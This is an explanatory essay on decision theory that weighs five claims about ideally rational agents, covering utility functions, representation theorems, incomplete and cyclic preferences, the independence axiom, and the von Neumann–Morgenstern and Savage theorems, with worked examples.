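# Five claims about ideal rationality and whether they can be defended

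## Five claims about the ideally rational agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together, where an agent is anyone or anything able to deliberate and act. The orthodox view is expected utility theory. Roughly, it holds that someone who does not know how things will turn out should prefer the option with the greatest average value by her own standards, with likelier results counting for more. Philosophers and economists often express this by describing an ideally rational agent with a utility function, which assigns numbers to the things that might happen, with higher numbers for what she prefers.

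People use the phrase "has a utility function" to mean different things. They may mean that the agent follows a textbook decision theory, that she maximises expected utility, or only that what she cares about could be described mathematically. Some people also take the phrase to imply a view about ethics, either that only consequences matter or that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

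### Where the list comes from

A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, distinguished these claims in the discussion under Qiaochu Yuan's post *Against utility functions*. Yuan wanted people to stop talking about utility functions when discussing ethics for humans. He worried about people who think they know their own utility function, say bizarre things about what they ought to do and, worse, act on them. One reader objected that without utility functions nobody can define expected-utility maximisation, and so nobody can say what it is to be ideally rational in pursuing one's aims. Another reader did not accept that standard of rationality. The commenter replied to this second reader that talk of utility functions could be useful to anyone who believed at least one of the following, if only as a concrete example of what they meant.

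1. An ideally rational agent uses one of the standard decision theories. A decision theory is a general rule for getting from beliefs and desires to a choice, and the commenter's examples were von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, evidential decision theory and causal decision theory. A smoker wondering whether to quit would put the question through the same rule that she would use to choose a mortgage.
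2. An ideally rational agent maximises expected utility. Someone going for a walk considers how bad a soaking would be and how likely rain is, and carries an umbrella if that comes out better on average.
3. An ideally rational agent is a consequentialist, who judges what to do by what would come of it. Having promised to help a friend move house, she breaks the promise if the results of breaking it, all taken together, would be better.
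4. An ideally rational agent evaluates the parts of a thing separately and adds the results. A woman looking for a flat gives each one points for rent, for light and for the journey to work, and takes the flat with the highest total.
5. An ideally rational agent has values that a clearly defined mathematical object can represent. A ranking of three holiday destinations from worst to best is an object of this kind.

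The claim about adding depends heavily on what the parts are. For an expected-utility maximiser, as the commenter noted, they are the possible outcomes of an act. For a utilitarian, they are the individual people in each possible world. For the flat-hunter, they are the features of a flat. Adding up features can easily fail, because the value of one may depend on another. A diner who likes white wine with fish and red wine with beef cannot score the wine before she knows the dish. She might still add across possible outcomes when she is unsure which dish she will get.

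The reader who had rejected the standard responded to each of the five claims. This reader definitely did not accept the claims about standard decision theories and expected utility, and was fairly sure the one about adding should be rejected too. Consequentialism seemed plausible for an ideal agent but far from clear, though the reader was not a consequentialist and did not want to be one, except perhaps in some utopian future. The claim about mathematical representation seemed almost tautological because, in the reader's view, everything is a mathematical object. The reply contains too little argument to settle any of the claims, but it shows that one person can have four different attitudes to the five claims that "has a utility function" lumps together.

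### Preferences, outcomes and prospects

To prefer tea to coffee is to find tea more desirable or more worth choosing, and to be indifferent is to find them equally so. Some economists use "preference" to mean only a pattern in what people choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. The distinction matters because someone who faces two options has to pick something. If preferences are just choices, her pick gives her a preference between the options, whereas if they are judgements, she may pick one without having judged how they compare.

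She ultimately compares outcomes. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an outcome is a description of how things turn out that settles everything the agent cares about. If she enjoys lemonade more in the heat, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not an outcome, because it leaves out the weather. "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" might be one, but if she also cares who drinks it with her, the description has to include that too.

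People usually can't choose an outcome directly. They choose between prospects, also called lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. In roulette, the wheel fixes the probabilities. But even with good weather records, a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit must judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to this mountain on this day, so her probabilities are her own degrees of confidence.

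A utility function assigns real numbers to outcomes or prospects so that more preferred ones get higher numbers. The numbers need not measure pleasure or money, and the preferences they represent need not be selfish. Someone who cares mostly about her neighbours gives high utilities to outcomes in which they do well.

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility. Take the walker again, and suppose that she thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent and that her utilities are these:

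| | No rain (0.8) | Rain (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable: 10 | miserable and wet: 0 |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable: 7 | comfortable: 7 |

Without the umbrella, her expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. With it, she gets 7 whatever the weather, so an expected-utility maximiser leaves the umbrella at home. If the forecast worsens to a 40 per cent chance of rain, her expected utility without it falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and she takes the umbrella, though what she wants has not changed. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is 30 per cent.

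### Numbers that order and numbers that measure

This calculation makes sense only if the 10, the 7 and the 0 represent more than the order of the walker's preferences. If the 7 were a 9, she would still rank the three kinds of walk the same way, but at a 20 per cent chance of rain, taking the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, by 9 to 8. So her ranking alone doesn't determine which act has the higher expected utility.

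Utilities are called ordinal if they record only the order of an agent's preferences, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *zero utils why utility wants to be additive*, gives the example of someone who prefers green tea to black. He could assign 5 to green and 1 to black, or 3.89 to green and −300 to black, and he would choose green either way.

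The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, used chance to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with three holidays. Suppose someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds change until she is indifferent. Suppose she is indifferent when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Since she finds Bangkok exactly as good as the lottery, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4. If she had accepted the lottery at a very small chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would have had a utility close to 0.

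The result is an interval-valued, or cardinal, utility function. As on a temperature scale, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but the rest is not. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has to be 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In general, if u is a cardinal utility function for somebody's preferences, the only other functions that represent them equally well have the form a × u + b, where a is greater than zero.

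The method assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which is part of what is in dispute. Von Neumann and Morgenstern tried to justify this assumption by deriving expected utility from conditions on preferences alone. Even if the assumption is justified, the numbers don't measure an absolute level of value or allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may have identical preferences over the three cities and every lottery between them, even though Cardiff would delight one and is merely the least bad option for the other.

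### What makes an agent "ideally" rational

An ideally rational agent has unlimited memory, time and computing power. Theorists use her to state what rationality requires before making allowances for human limits such as tiredness or slow arithmetic. She can still be uncertain about facts such as whether it will rain, so she needs expected utility to decide what to do.

Much of the disagreement under *Against utility functions* is about this idealisation. Yuan thought that people read too much into von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. He pointed out that real agents don't know probabilities or utilities to arbitrary precision, can't work out the sums before they have to act, and don't settle at the beginning of time how they will behave forever. One commenter replied that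 precision and speed matter to an agent who consults an explicit table of utilities before each act, but that the theorem doesn't assume such an agent. It concerns the pattern in a set of preferences, however that pattern arose. Another reply was that choosing step by step is mathematically equivalent to fixing in advance a response to everything one might learn, though planning in advance could take vastly more computation. Yuan answered that humans don't do this, even approximately.

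He is surely right about humans. But the replies are good if they are about an ideal agent, for whom computation takes no time or effort. They also show that "having" a utility function is ambiguous. A person may have one in the sense that her preferences fit it, as a thrown ball's path fits an equation, even if she has never calculated with it.

### Requirement, permission and model

All five claims have the form "an ideally rational agent has property X", and people use that form to mean at least three things. They may mean that X is required, so anyone who lacks it is to that extent irrational. They may mean that X is permitted, so an ideal agent could have it without making a mistake, though another ideal agent might not have it. Or they may mean that it is useful, for some purpose, to model agents as if they had X.

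Completeness is the condition that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think not, because they hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but does not require her to make them. They can accept that someone may rank every such pair, so they can treat complete preferences as rationally permitted but not required.

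The three readings also need different kinds of defence. One convincing example of an agent who violates a requirement without making a mistake is enough to refute it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread argued this way, noting that many apparently intelligent and rational people violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and continue to do so after someone points out the violation. The commenter tentatively blamed the conditions. This behaviour is some evidence against a requirement, but it is weak until someone shows that these people have good reasons and are not just being stubborn. It is no evidence against a permission. To defend a permission, it is enough to describe one agent who fits the claim and show that nothing is wrong with her.

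Yuan compared utility functions to the quantum wave function, which applies to any physical system but is useless for most of the predictions people want to make. His opponent pointed out that nobody would write everyday software on a Turing machine, the abstract computer of mathematical theory, and that this doesn't make Turing machines useless. Both comparisons seem fair, which suggests that we can't judge a model without saying what it is for. We therefore have to ask separately whether each of the five claims is defensible as a requirement, as a permission and as a model. A claim that is hopeless as a requirement may still work well as one of the others.

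### Consistency and good aims

None of this bears on whether the agent wants the right things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation. Something has gone badly wrong with a man who cares more about his collection of bottle tops than about his children's health, but the fault lies outside this minimal theory, because his preferences can still be complete, stable and perfectly coherent.

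A commenter on *Against utility functions* who otherwise defended utility functions wanted more emphasis on the danger of bad aims. The commenter held that having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational, and that people should not act as if they had a utility function until they know how to find one that isn't wrong. Yuan went further, arguing that consistency is no virtue in someone who becomes consistent in the wrong direction, and that conflicting motives may protect a person from extremely bad decisions. This is sensible advice for people who are unsure what they value, but the danger comes from acting on a mistaken account of one's own values, so it is not an objection to consistency as part of ideal rationality.

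Consequentialism is the hardest claim on this list to classify. If it means only that an agent ranks her acts by ranking everything that would result from them, it is a claim about how her attitudes fit together, like the claims about expected utility and representation. Many moral philosophers mean more than that. If a consequentialist must give her own promises no more weight than anyone else's, the claim is partly about what she should care about, and consistency alone will not establish it.

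## Can an agent's values always be represented mathematically?

The reader who called this claim almost tautological was right about one version of it. A list of what an agent would do in every situation it could face is a function from situations to actions, so it is a mathematical object, and it describes the agent's choices perfectly. People who say that an agent has a utility function usually mean more than that. They may mean that real numbers can rank the agent's options by preference. Or they may mean that the numbers measure something about the agent, because it consults them when it decides or because it cares about each outcome to the degree they indicate. These claims need separate arguments, since an agent's choices may fit no numerical ranking, or may fit one that the agent never consults.

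### Any behaviour maximises some function

The list of choices is easy to turn into a utility function. A history is everything that happens to an agent and everything she does, from beginning to end. The function assigns 1 to a history if she acts at every point in it as she really would, and 0 to every other history. Her actual behaviour produces a history with utility 1 however events turn out, so its expected utility is 1 whatever the probabilities of events, and nothing she could do would score higher. The construction uses no information about what she wants, so it works equally well for any agent, and even for a simple device such as a thermostat.

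Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, adds a rock that maximises the value of sitting there. He also describes someone who pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She seems to have wasted three dollars, but she may have preferred oranges to apples at the first swap, pears to oranges at the second and apples to pears at the third, in which case her preferences were never circular.

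Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, used this fact to argue against the idea that any system that maximises expected utility must be pursuing goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The argument is sound, but it concerns behaviour that nobody has yet interpreted as expressing particular preferences.

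Carlsmith asks separately which preferences a system has and whether a utility function can represent them. Some preferences can't be represented this way. If someone prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud and mud to puppies, no function can give the preferred option a higher number in all three pairs. As for which preferences a system has, Carlsmith thinks that a rock has none and that a twitching madman doesn't really want to twitch in exactly the way he does. If God offered the madman one button that creates a world where he twitches that way and another that creates a world where he is healthy, he would not reliably press the first, but would twitch until he hit one of them by accident.

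This seems right about the madman, though Carlsmith offers no general method for finding out what a system prefers. Looking for simple explanations is a partial method. A commenter on *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* noted that utility theory strictly rules out no behaviour, but that expecting agents to have simple goals and simple beliefs leads to different predictions than expecting them to follow simple rules of behaviour. The function built from histories is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing everything the agent would do.

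### Which differences between outcomes count

Even when we know what someone prefers, we have to decide how finely to describe the options. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences look cyclic. But Maurice may say that staying at home is cowardly when he has turned down mountaineering and isn't cowardly when he has only turned down Rome. He then has four options instead of three, and his preferences no longer form a cycle. He ranks staying at home after turning down Rome first, visiting Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering last.

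Maurice may be sincere. But in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) reconstructs Broome's worry that anyone can explain away any cycle by redescribing its outcomes, so that transitivity no longer forbids anything. Broome suggested two ways to stop this. One is a principle of individuation, which counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets Maurice describe outcomes as finely as he likes but requires him to be indifferent between two of them when no difference between them could justify a preference. On either approach, Maurice escapes the charge of irrationality only if it is reasonable to care about looking cowardly.

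Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* needs a rule of this kind for a different reason. He argues that cyclic preferences are irrational because they can lead someone to pay for a thing she could have kept for free. She might reply that having the thing but being poorer is a different outcome when she could have kept it for free, and that she dislikes only that outcome. He points out that if redescriptions like this were always allowed, any sequence of choices would be compatible with requirements such as having no cyclic preferences. His rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

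These rules are a problem for followers of David Hume, who thought it would not be unreasonable for someone to let the world end to save her finger from a scratch. A moderate Humean thinks that any preference is rational as long as it fits with the agent's other preferences. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argued that this position is unstable. If the Humean rejects every requirement of indifference, consistency permits any pattern of choice. If she accepts one, she is saying that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

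James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by asking what Maurice himself cares about. If Maurice cares how staying at home relates to the alternative he gave up, he should be able to say that staying at home after declining Rome is better than mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. If he had failed to notice the cycle, he is irrational. Mamou objects with Mauricette, who has the same cycle because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may be reasonable, yet she fails Dreier's test because it compares ways of staying at home, while her reason concerns ways of going to Rome. Dreier could extend the test to every such comparison, but Mamou thinks this would ask too much of an agent, which is true of a person but not of an ideal agent.

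The more serious difficulty is that Dreier's test excludes only insincere redescriptions. It would exclude the madman, who doesn't care about his exact twitches, but not an agent who sincerely wanted to produce one particular sequence of twitches and nothing else. Broome and Gustafsson can exclude her only by judging what is worth caring about, and a purely formal theory of consistency can't include such a judgement.

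### When real numbers can order the options

Given a fixed set of options, a function that assigns a real number to each one can match an agent's preferences and indifferences only if they are complete and transitive. This is because, of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if one number is larger than a second, which is larger than a third, then the first is larger than the third.

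If the options can go in a list, even an endless one, completeness and transitivity of the agent's preferences are also enough to represent them with numbers. We can number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each option x the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which the agent prefers x to the nth option. If she prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so x gets a larger sum. If she is indifferent between x and y, they beat the same options and get the same sum.

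But some sets, such as the set of all points on a plane, are too large to list. A ranking of such a set has a real-valued representation only if it meets a further condition. There must be a list of options such that, whenever the agent prefers x to y, some option z on the list is no better than x and no worse than y.

The standard example of a ranking that fails this condition is the lexicographic one, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose a mother judges houses first by how safe they are and compares their gardens only when two houses are exactly equally safe. Write a house as (s, g), where s measures safety and g measures the garden, and suppose that each can be any real number. She prefers (s, g) to (t, h) if s is greater than t, or if s equals t and g is greater than h. Her preferences are complete and transitive. The proof that no real-valued function u represents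 them is short:

1. For every level of safety s, she prefers (s, 1) to (s, 0). So u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0), and there is a gap between these two numbers.
2. Every gap between two real numbers contains a rational number, which is a fraction of whole numbers. Choose one from the gap for s and call it q(s).
3. If s is greater than t, she prefers (s, 0) to (t, 1), so u(s, 0) is greater than u(t, 1). The whole gap for s therefore lies above the whole gap for t, and q(s) is different from q(t).
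4. So every real number s has a rational number q(s) of its own. This is impossible, because the rational numbers can go in a list and the real numbers can't.

A pair of numbers, with a rule for comparing pairs, describes the mother's values exactly, so they can be represented mathematically even though no single scale represents them. If safety and gardens were scored only in whole points from zero upwards, a single scale would work too. For instance, s + g/(g + 1) always puts the safer house first. But no single scale works if she compares lotteries over houses by their expected safety and then by their expected garden, because probabilities vary continuously.

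Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, gives an example that involves infinity in another way. Someone entering heaven chooses how happy to be on each of infinitely many days, where each day's happiness is a whole number. Plausibly, one sequence of days is better than another if it is happier on all but finitely many days. Given any list of sequences, we can build one that is better than all of them by making its happiness on day n exceed everything in the first n days of the first n sequences. But any set of real numbers without a largest member contains a list of numbers such that each member of the set is smaller than some number on the list. So real numbers can't represent this ordering of sequences. Easwaran mentions larger number systems that might, but he thinks a theory of rational preference needs only an ordering.

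### Agents without a single utility function

Someone may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them, which is what philosophers call a preferential gap. Easwaran's example is a choice between life in the army and life in the priesthood, which may be too different to compare overall. One function can't represent this. If it gave the two lives different numbers, it would imply a preference, and if it gave them the same number, a small pay rise in the army would make the army better than the priesthood. A set of functions can do it, on the rule that she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher number:

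| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 10 | 5 |
| Army with a pay rise | 11 | 6 |
| Priesthood | 5 | 10 |

She prefers the better-paid army life to the ordinary one because both functions rank it higher. One function ranks the priesthood above both versions of army life and the other ranks it below both, so she has no preference between the priesthood and either version.

Economists and statisticians have extended this idea to lotteries by using sets of expected utilities. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) use a convex cone instead. Suppose that someone prefers a half chance of a prize to a one-fifth chance. Subtracting the second lottery from the first gives a 0.3 shift in probability from no prize to the prize. The cone contains every such difference between a preferred lottery and a less preferred one, as well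 as the positive multiples and sums of these differences. According to Zaffalon and Miranda, cones can represent more agents than sets of probabilities and utilities can, including some for whom no chance of a lesser good makes up for losing a greater one.

Representing cyclic preferences requires a function that takes two options at once. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn represented preferences like hers with skew-symmetric functions. Such a function φ gives each pair of options a number, and swapping the options reverses the number's sign, so φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). She prefers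 x to y when φ(x, y) is positive.

These functions also apply to lotteries. Suppose φ(one, two), φ(two, three) and φ(three, one) are all 1. Comparing one lump for certain with an even chance of two or three then gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so she is indifferent. If her preference for three lumps over one is twice as strong, the comparison gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½, so she prefers the lottery. Cyclic preferences, including their strengths, can therefore be represented precisely in mathematical terms, even if it would be irrational to have them.

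Some agents' choices can't be described even by comparing two options at a time. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing if only one is left, so her choice between an apple and nothing depends on what else is available. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two similar cases of Sen's. In one, a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so she chooses the middle slice of three but the smallest if the largest is gone. In the other, someone accepts an invitation to tea but stays at home if her host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer tells her something about the host.

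All three violate a condition that Sen called property α, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed. Anyone who picks the best option by a fixed ranking satisfies this condition. A choice function, which assigns to each menu what the agent picks from it, can still describe the guests, because it doesn't have to treat an option the same way on every menu.

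The obvious reply is that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different outcomes. Broome's principle would allow this distinction because it is reasonable to care about manners. Baccelli and Mongin object that the redescribed menus no longer overlap, so property α holds only because it no longer applies to them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz still prefers to keep the simple rule and constrain the utility function, although he grants that defining utility over material goods alone and changing the rule may sometimes be more convenient. His approach seems to explain the guest's reasons better, since she does care about manners. But we can learn something about her choices from it only if we also specify how much manners matter to her and keep to that in other cases.

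### Are the utilities real?

Even if someone's preferences fit a utility function, it doesn't follow that the numbers measure how much she wants things. Results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's are called representation theorems, and some derive both an agent's utilities and her probabilities from her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* argues that such theorems tell us little about her mind. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human cashier, even though it isn't one. Similarly, if Sherlock Holmes kept all his preferences but acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires, the theorem would still assign him the same probabilities and utilities, even though they would no longer describe what he believes and wants.

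The utilities we assign to the walker with the umbrella depend on the decision rule we pair them with. Her utilities were 10 for a dry walk without an umbrella, 7 for a walk with one and 0 for a soaking, and she maximised expected utility. If we instead give her 100, 49 and 0, and say that she maximises the expected square root of these numbers, she makes exactly the same choices. Yet carrying the umbrella is 70 per cent of the way from the worst outcome to the best on the original numbers, and 49 per cent on the new ones. Lyle Zynda made the same point about belief. He argued that someone whose preferences fit the laws of probability can also be represented as having degrees of belief that violate those laws, if the decision rule changes to compensate. Elliott stresses in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that a representation theorem picks out one set of utilities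 only after we have assumed a particular rule.

One response is that utilities only summarise preferences. Easwaran describes this as the orthodox view and points out an odd consequence, which is that nobody can disobey decision theory's apparent advice to prefer whatever has the highest expected utility. If someone's preferences don't fit the calculation, the utilities in it weren't hers. Meacham and Weisberg make a related complaint, using the example of people who drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say that these people maximise expected utility because they love a proportional bargain. But if utility includes every impulse and bias that affects a choice, the claim that people maximise it is no longer interesting.

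Easwaran therefore starts with probabilities and utilities and works out what an agent ought to prefer. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* describes an earlier theory by Martin Peterson that also starts with the agent's probabilities and utilities. Starting there makes sense of the advice, but it requires an independent account of what a utility is. Samir Okasha thinks that psychologically real utilities suit a theory of how people behave, but that a theory of how they ought to choose must treat utilities as merely representing preferences.

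Okasha's position clearly helps anyone who relies on representation theorems, because an agent can be assigned utilities if her preferences meet the theorems' conditions, and nobody has to show that she has numerical utilities in her head. Its drawback is that the theorems can't show that someone who already has real degrees of desire should maximise their expected value. They show at most that her preferences should fit some utility function or other. So the claim that an ideal agent must consult or care about her utilities needs a separate argument, though an ideal agent may do so.

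### Utilities for events instead of worlds

The textbook account assigns utilities primarily to outcomes, but a utility function could also have a different domain. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) criticises a stricter version of the textbook account, which he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, her utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired precision.

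Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. They assign utilities directly to events, which are things that might be true, such as "I have a picnic". An event can leave a great deal open. If two events A and B can't both happen, the utility of "A or B" has to be the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

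Suppose a picnic in the sun has probability 0.6 and utility 10, while a picnic in the rain has probability 0.2 and utility 2. Then "I have a picnic" has a utility of (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.8 = 8. The agent could divide the sunny picnic further, according to who comes or what they eat, and she never has to reach a complete description of the world. Under the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, every event can be divided again, so there is no complete description. This seems much closer to how people value things. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

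He also uses events to handle values that no computer could calculate from a complete world. Suppose someone gets a utility of 10 if she ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. A program that reads through her whole future, day by day, can report 10 when it finds a press. But if she never presses the button, the program searches forever, because no finite number of days without a press rules out a later one. If she assigns values to events instead, she needs only a probability that she will press the button, which she can update each day without inspecting an infinite future. If this probability is 0.75 at the start, her expected utility is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. If it drops to 0.6 after a day without a press, her expected utility drops to 2.

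A reviewer of Demski's post accepted that it is a real problem to say how values defined over one picture of physics should carry over to a better one, but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker theory gives only a hint of a solution. The reviewer also doubted that we need uncomputable values and found a case where using events doesn't help. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. No program can compute the probability that she ever presses it, so she can't compute her expected utility either.

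Demski later said that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that his points about beliefs, utilities and computability were separate. The reviewer's example counts against the hope that using events will make values computable, but not against assigning utilities to events. That second proposal matters more here because an agent then needs no attitude to any complete world. A function can still represent the values of an agent of Jeffrey and Bolker's kind. Demski would go further and give up the function, leaving only expectations that the agent keeps revising however she likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets.

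## Expected-utility maximisation and the independence axiom

An agent can have a utility function without maximising its expected value. A very cautious person might rank lotteries by their worst possible outcomes, and someone else might accept a lower average utility in return for a smaller spread. Anyone who claims that an ideally rational agent must maximise expected utility has to explain what mistake these two people are making. One explanation comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which implies that such people violate at least one of four conditions on preferences between lotteries.

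### The four conditions

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.
3. Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
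4. Independence: she prefers A to B if and only if she prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. This holds for every C and every p above zero, and the same goes for indifference.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if she maximises the expected value of some utility function. It also assumes that she cares only about the overall chance of each outcome. If the prize in a raffle is a ticket for another raffle, she values the first raffle just as she would a single raffle with the same final chances.

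Philosophers also dispute completeness and continuity, but independence is the axiom that turns a ranking of lotteries into a ranking by average utility. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on LessWrong, gives an informal case for independence. Someone has to bet by mail on a coin toss. She wins $10,000 if she correctly bets on heads, $100 if she correctly bets on tails, and $1 if she is wrong. There is also a 3 per cent chance that the organiser will cancel the game and send her a book instead, whichever way she bet. Heads is the better bet if the game goes ahead, and her choice makes no difference if it is cancelled. So she should bet on heads, and she doesn't need to consider how much she would like the book.

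### How the proof works

We can illustrate the proof with the traveller choosing between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 because she finds it exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.75 chance of Cardiff, her favourite, and a 0.25 chance of Amsterdam, her least favourite. Continuity guarantees that every other city has a matching lottery. Suppose we add Dublin, and its matching lottery has a 0.5 chance of Cardiff, so its utility is 0.5. The rest of the proof relies on independence.

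1. Take a lottery with a 0.4 chance of Bangkok and a 0.6 chance of Dublin. By independence, she is indifferent if we replace Bangkok with its matching lottery, because the rest of the lottery stays the same. She is also indifferent if we then do the same with Dublin.
2. After both replacements, she can end up only in Cardiff or Amsterdam. Her chance of Cardiff is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is the expected utility of the lottery we started with.
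3. We can turn every other lottery into a chance of Cardiff in the same way, and she prefers whichever gives her the higher chance. This also follows from independence. A 0.6 chance of Cardiff differs from a 0.5 chance only in that 0.1 of the probability goes to Cardiff instead of Amsterdam, and she prefers Cardiff.

In general, if a lottery gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, she finds it exactly as good as a probability of p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) of getting the best outcome.

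The proof doesn't assume that she takes averages. But someone who cares about spread can object to the first step. The lottery between Bangkok and Dublin had no chance of sending her to Amsterdam, and the replacements introduce one. She may not mind this risk when the alternative is Bangkok for certain, yet mind it when it spoils an otherwise safe lottery, and independence rules out this pattern of preferences.

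### Savage's theorem

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as in roulette. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage instead derived the agent's probabilities from her preferences. His agent chooses between acts, and an act determines an outcome for each state the world might be in. If she would rather win a given prize in the event of rain than in the event of snow, Savage counts her as thinking rain more likely.

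This works only if the weather doesn't affect how much she wants the prize, so an umbrella would be a bad prize. It also requires that she would bet the same way with a different prize. Savage included both requirements among his axioms, along with one that lets her divide events as finely as she needs to. She can then compare rain with drawing a ticket numbered 1 to 30 from a hundred tickets she considers equally likely. If she doesn't mind which she bets on, her probability of rain is 0.3. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all his axioms, she can be represented as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit.

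Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event happens, a rational agent's preference between them must depend only on their outcomes when it doesn't happen. So the woman betting by post should still choose heads if the consolation prize is changed from a book to a bicycle.

Savage's theorem requires that, for every outcome, the agent has preferences about an act that produces it in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes found such acts implausible. If one outcome is total bliss for everyone, the agent must have preferences about an act that brings it about even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. An ideal agent could perhaps form such preferences, but it is hard to see why lacking them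 would make her irrational.

### Averages over many choices

A more direct argument for maximising expected utility is that it does best in the long run. Suppose that a bet costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, so the average profit is 10p. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the chance of making no profit as 37.7 per cent over ten bets, 2.8 per cent over a hundred, and less than one in a million over a thousand. This illustrates the law of large numbers. As someone repeats a gamble with independent results, her average gain becomes overwhelmingly likely to be close to the gamble's expected value.

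But people make many of their most important decisions only once or twice, such as which career to pursue or whom to marry. Carlsmith imagines a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand. The gamble saves ten lives on average, so it has the higher expected utility if every life counts equally. Someone who took it thousands of times, with independent chances, would almost certainly save about ten times as many people as someone who always saved the one. But someone who faces the choice only once will probably save nobody if she gambles, and what would happen over thousands of choices gives her no reason to do so. Carlsmith favours the gamble even then, but he agrees that it needs another argument.

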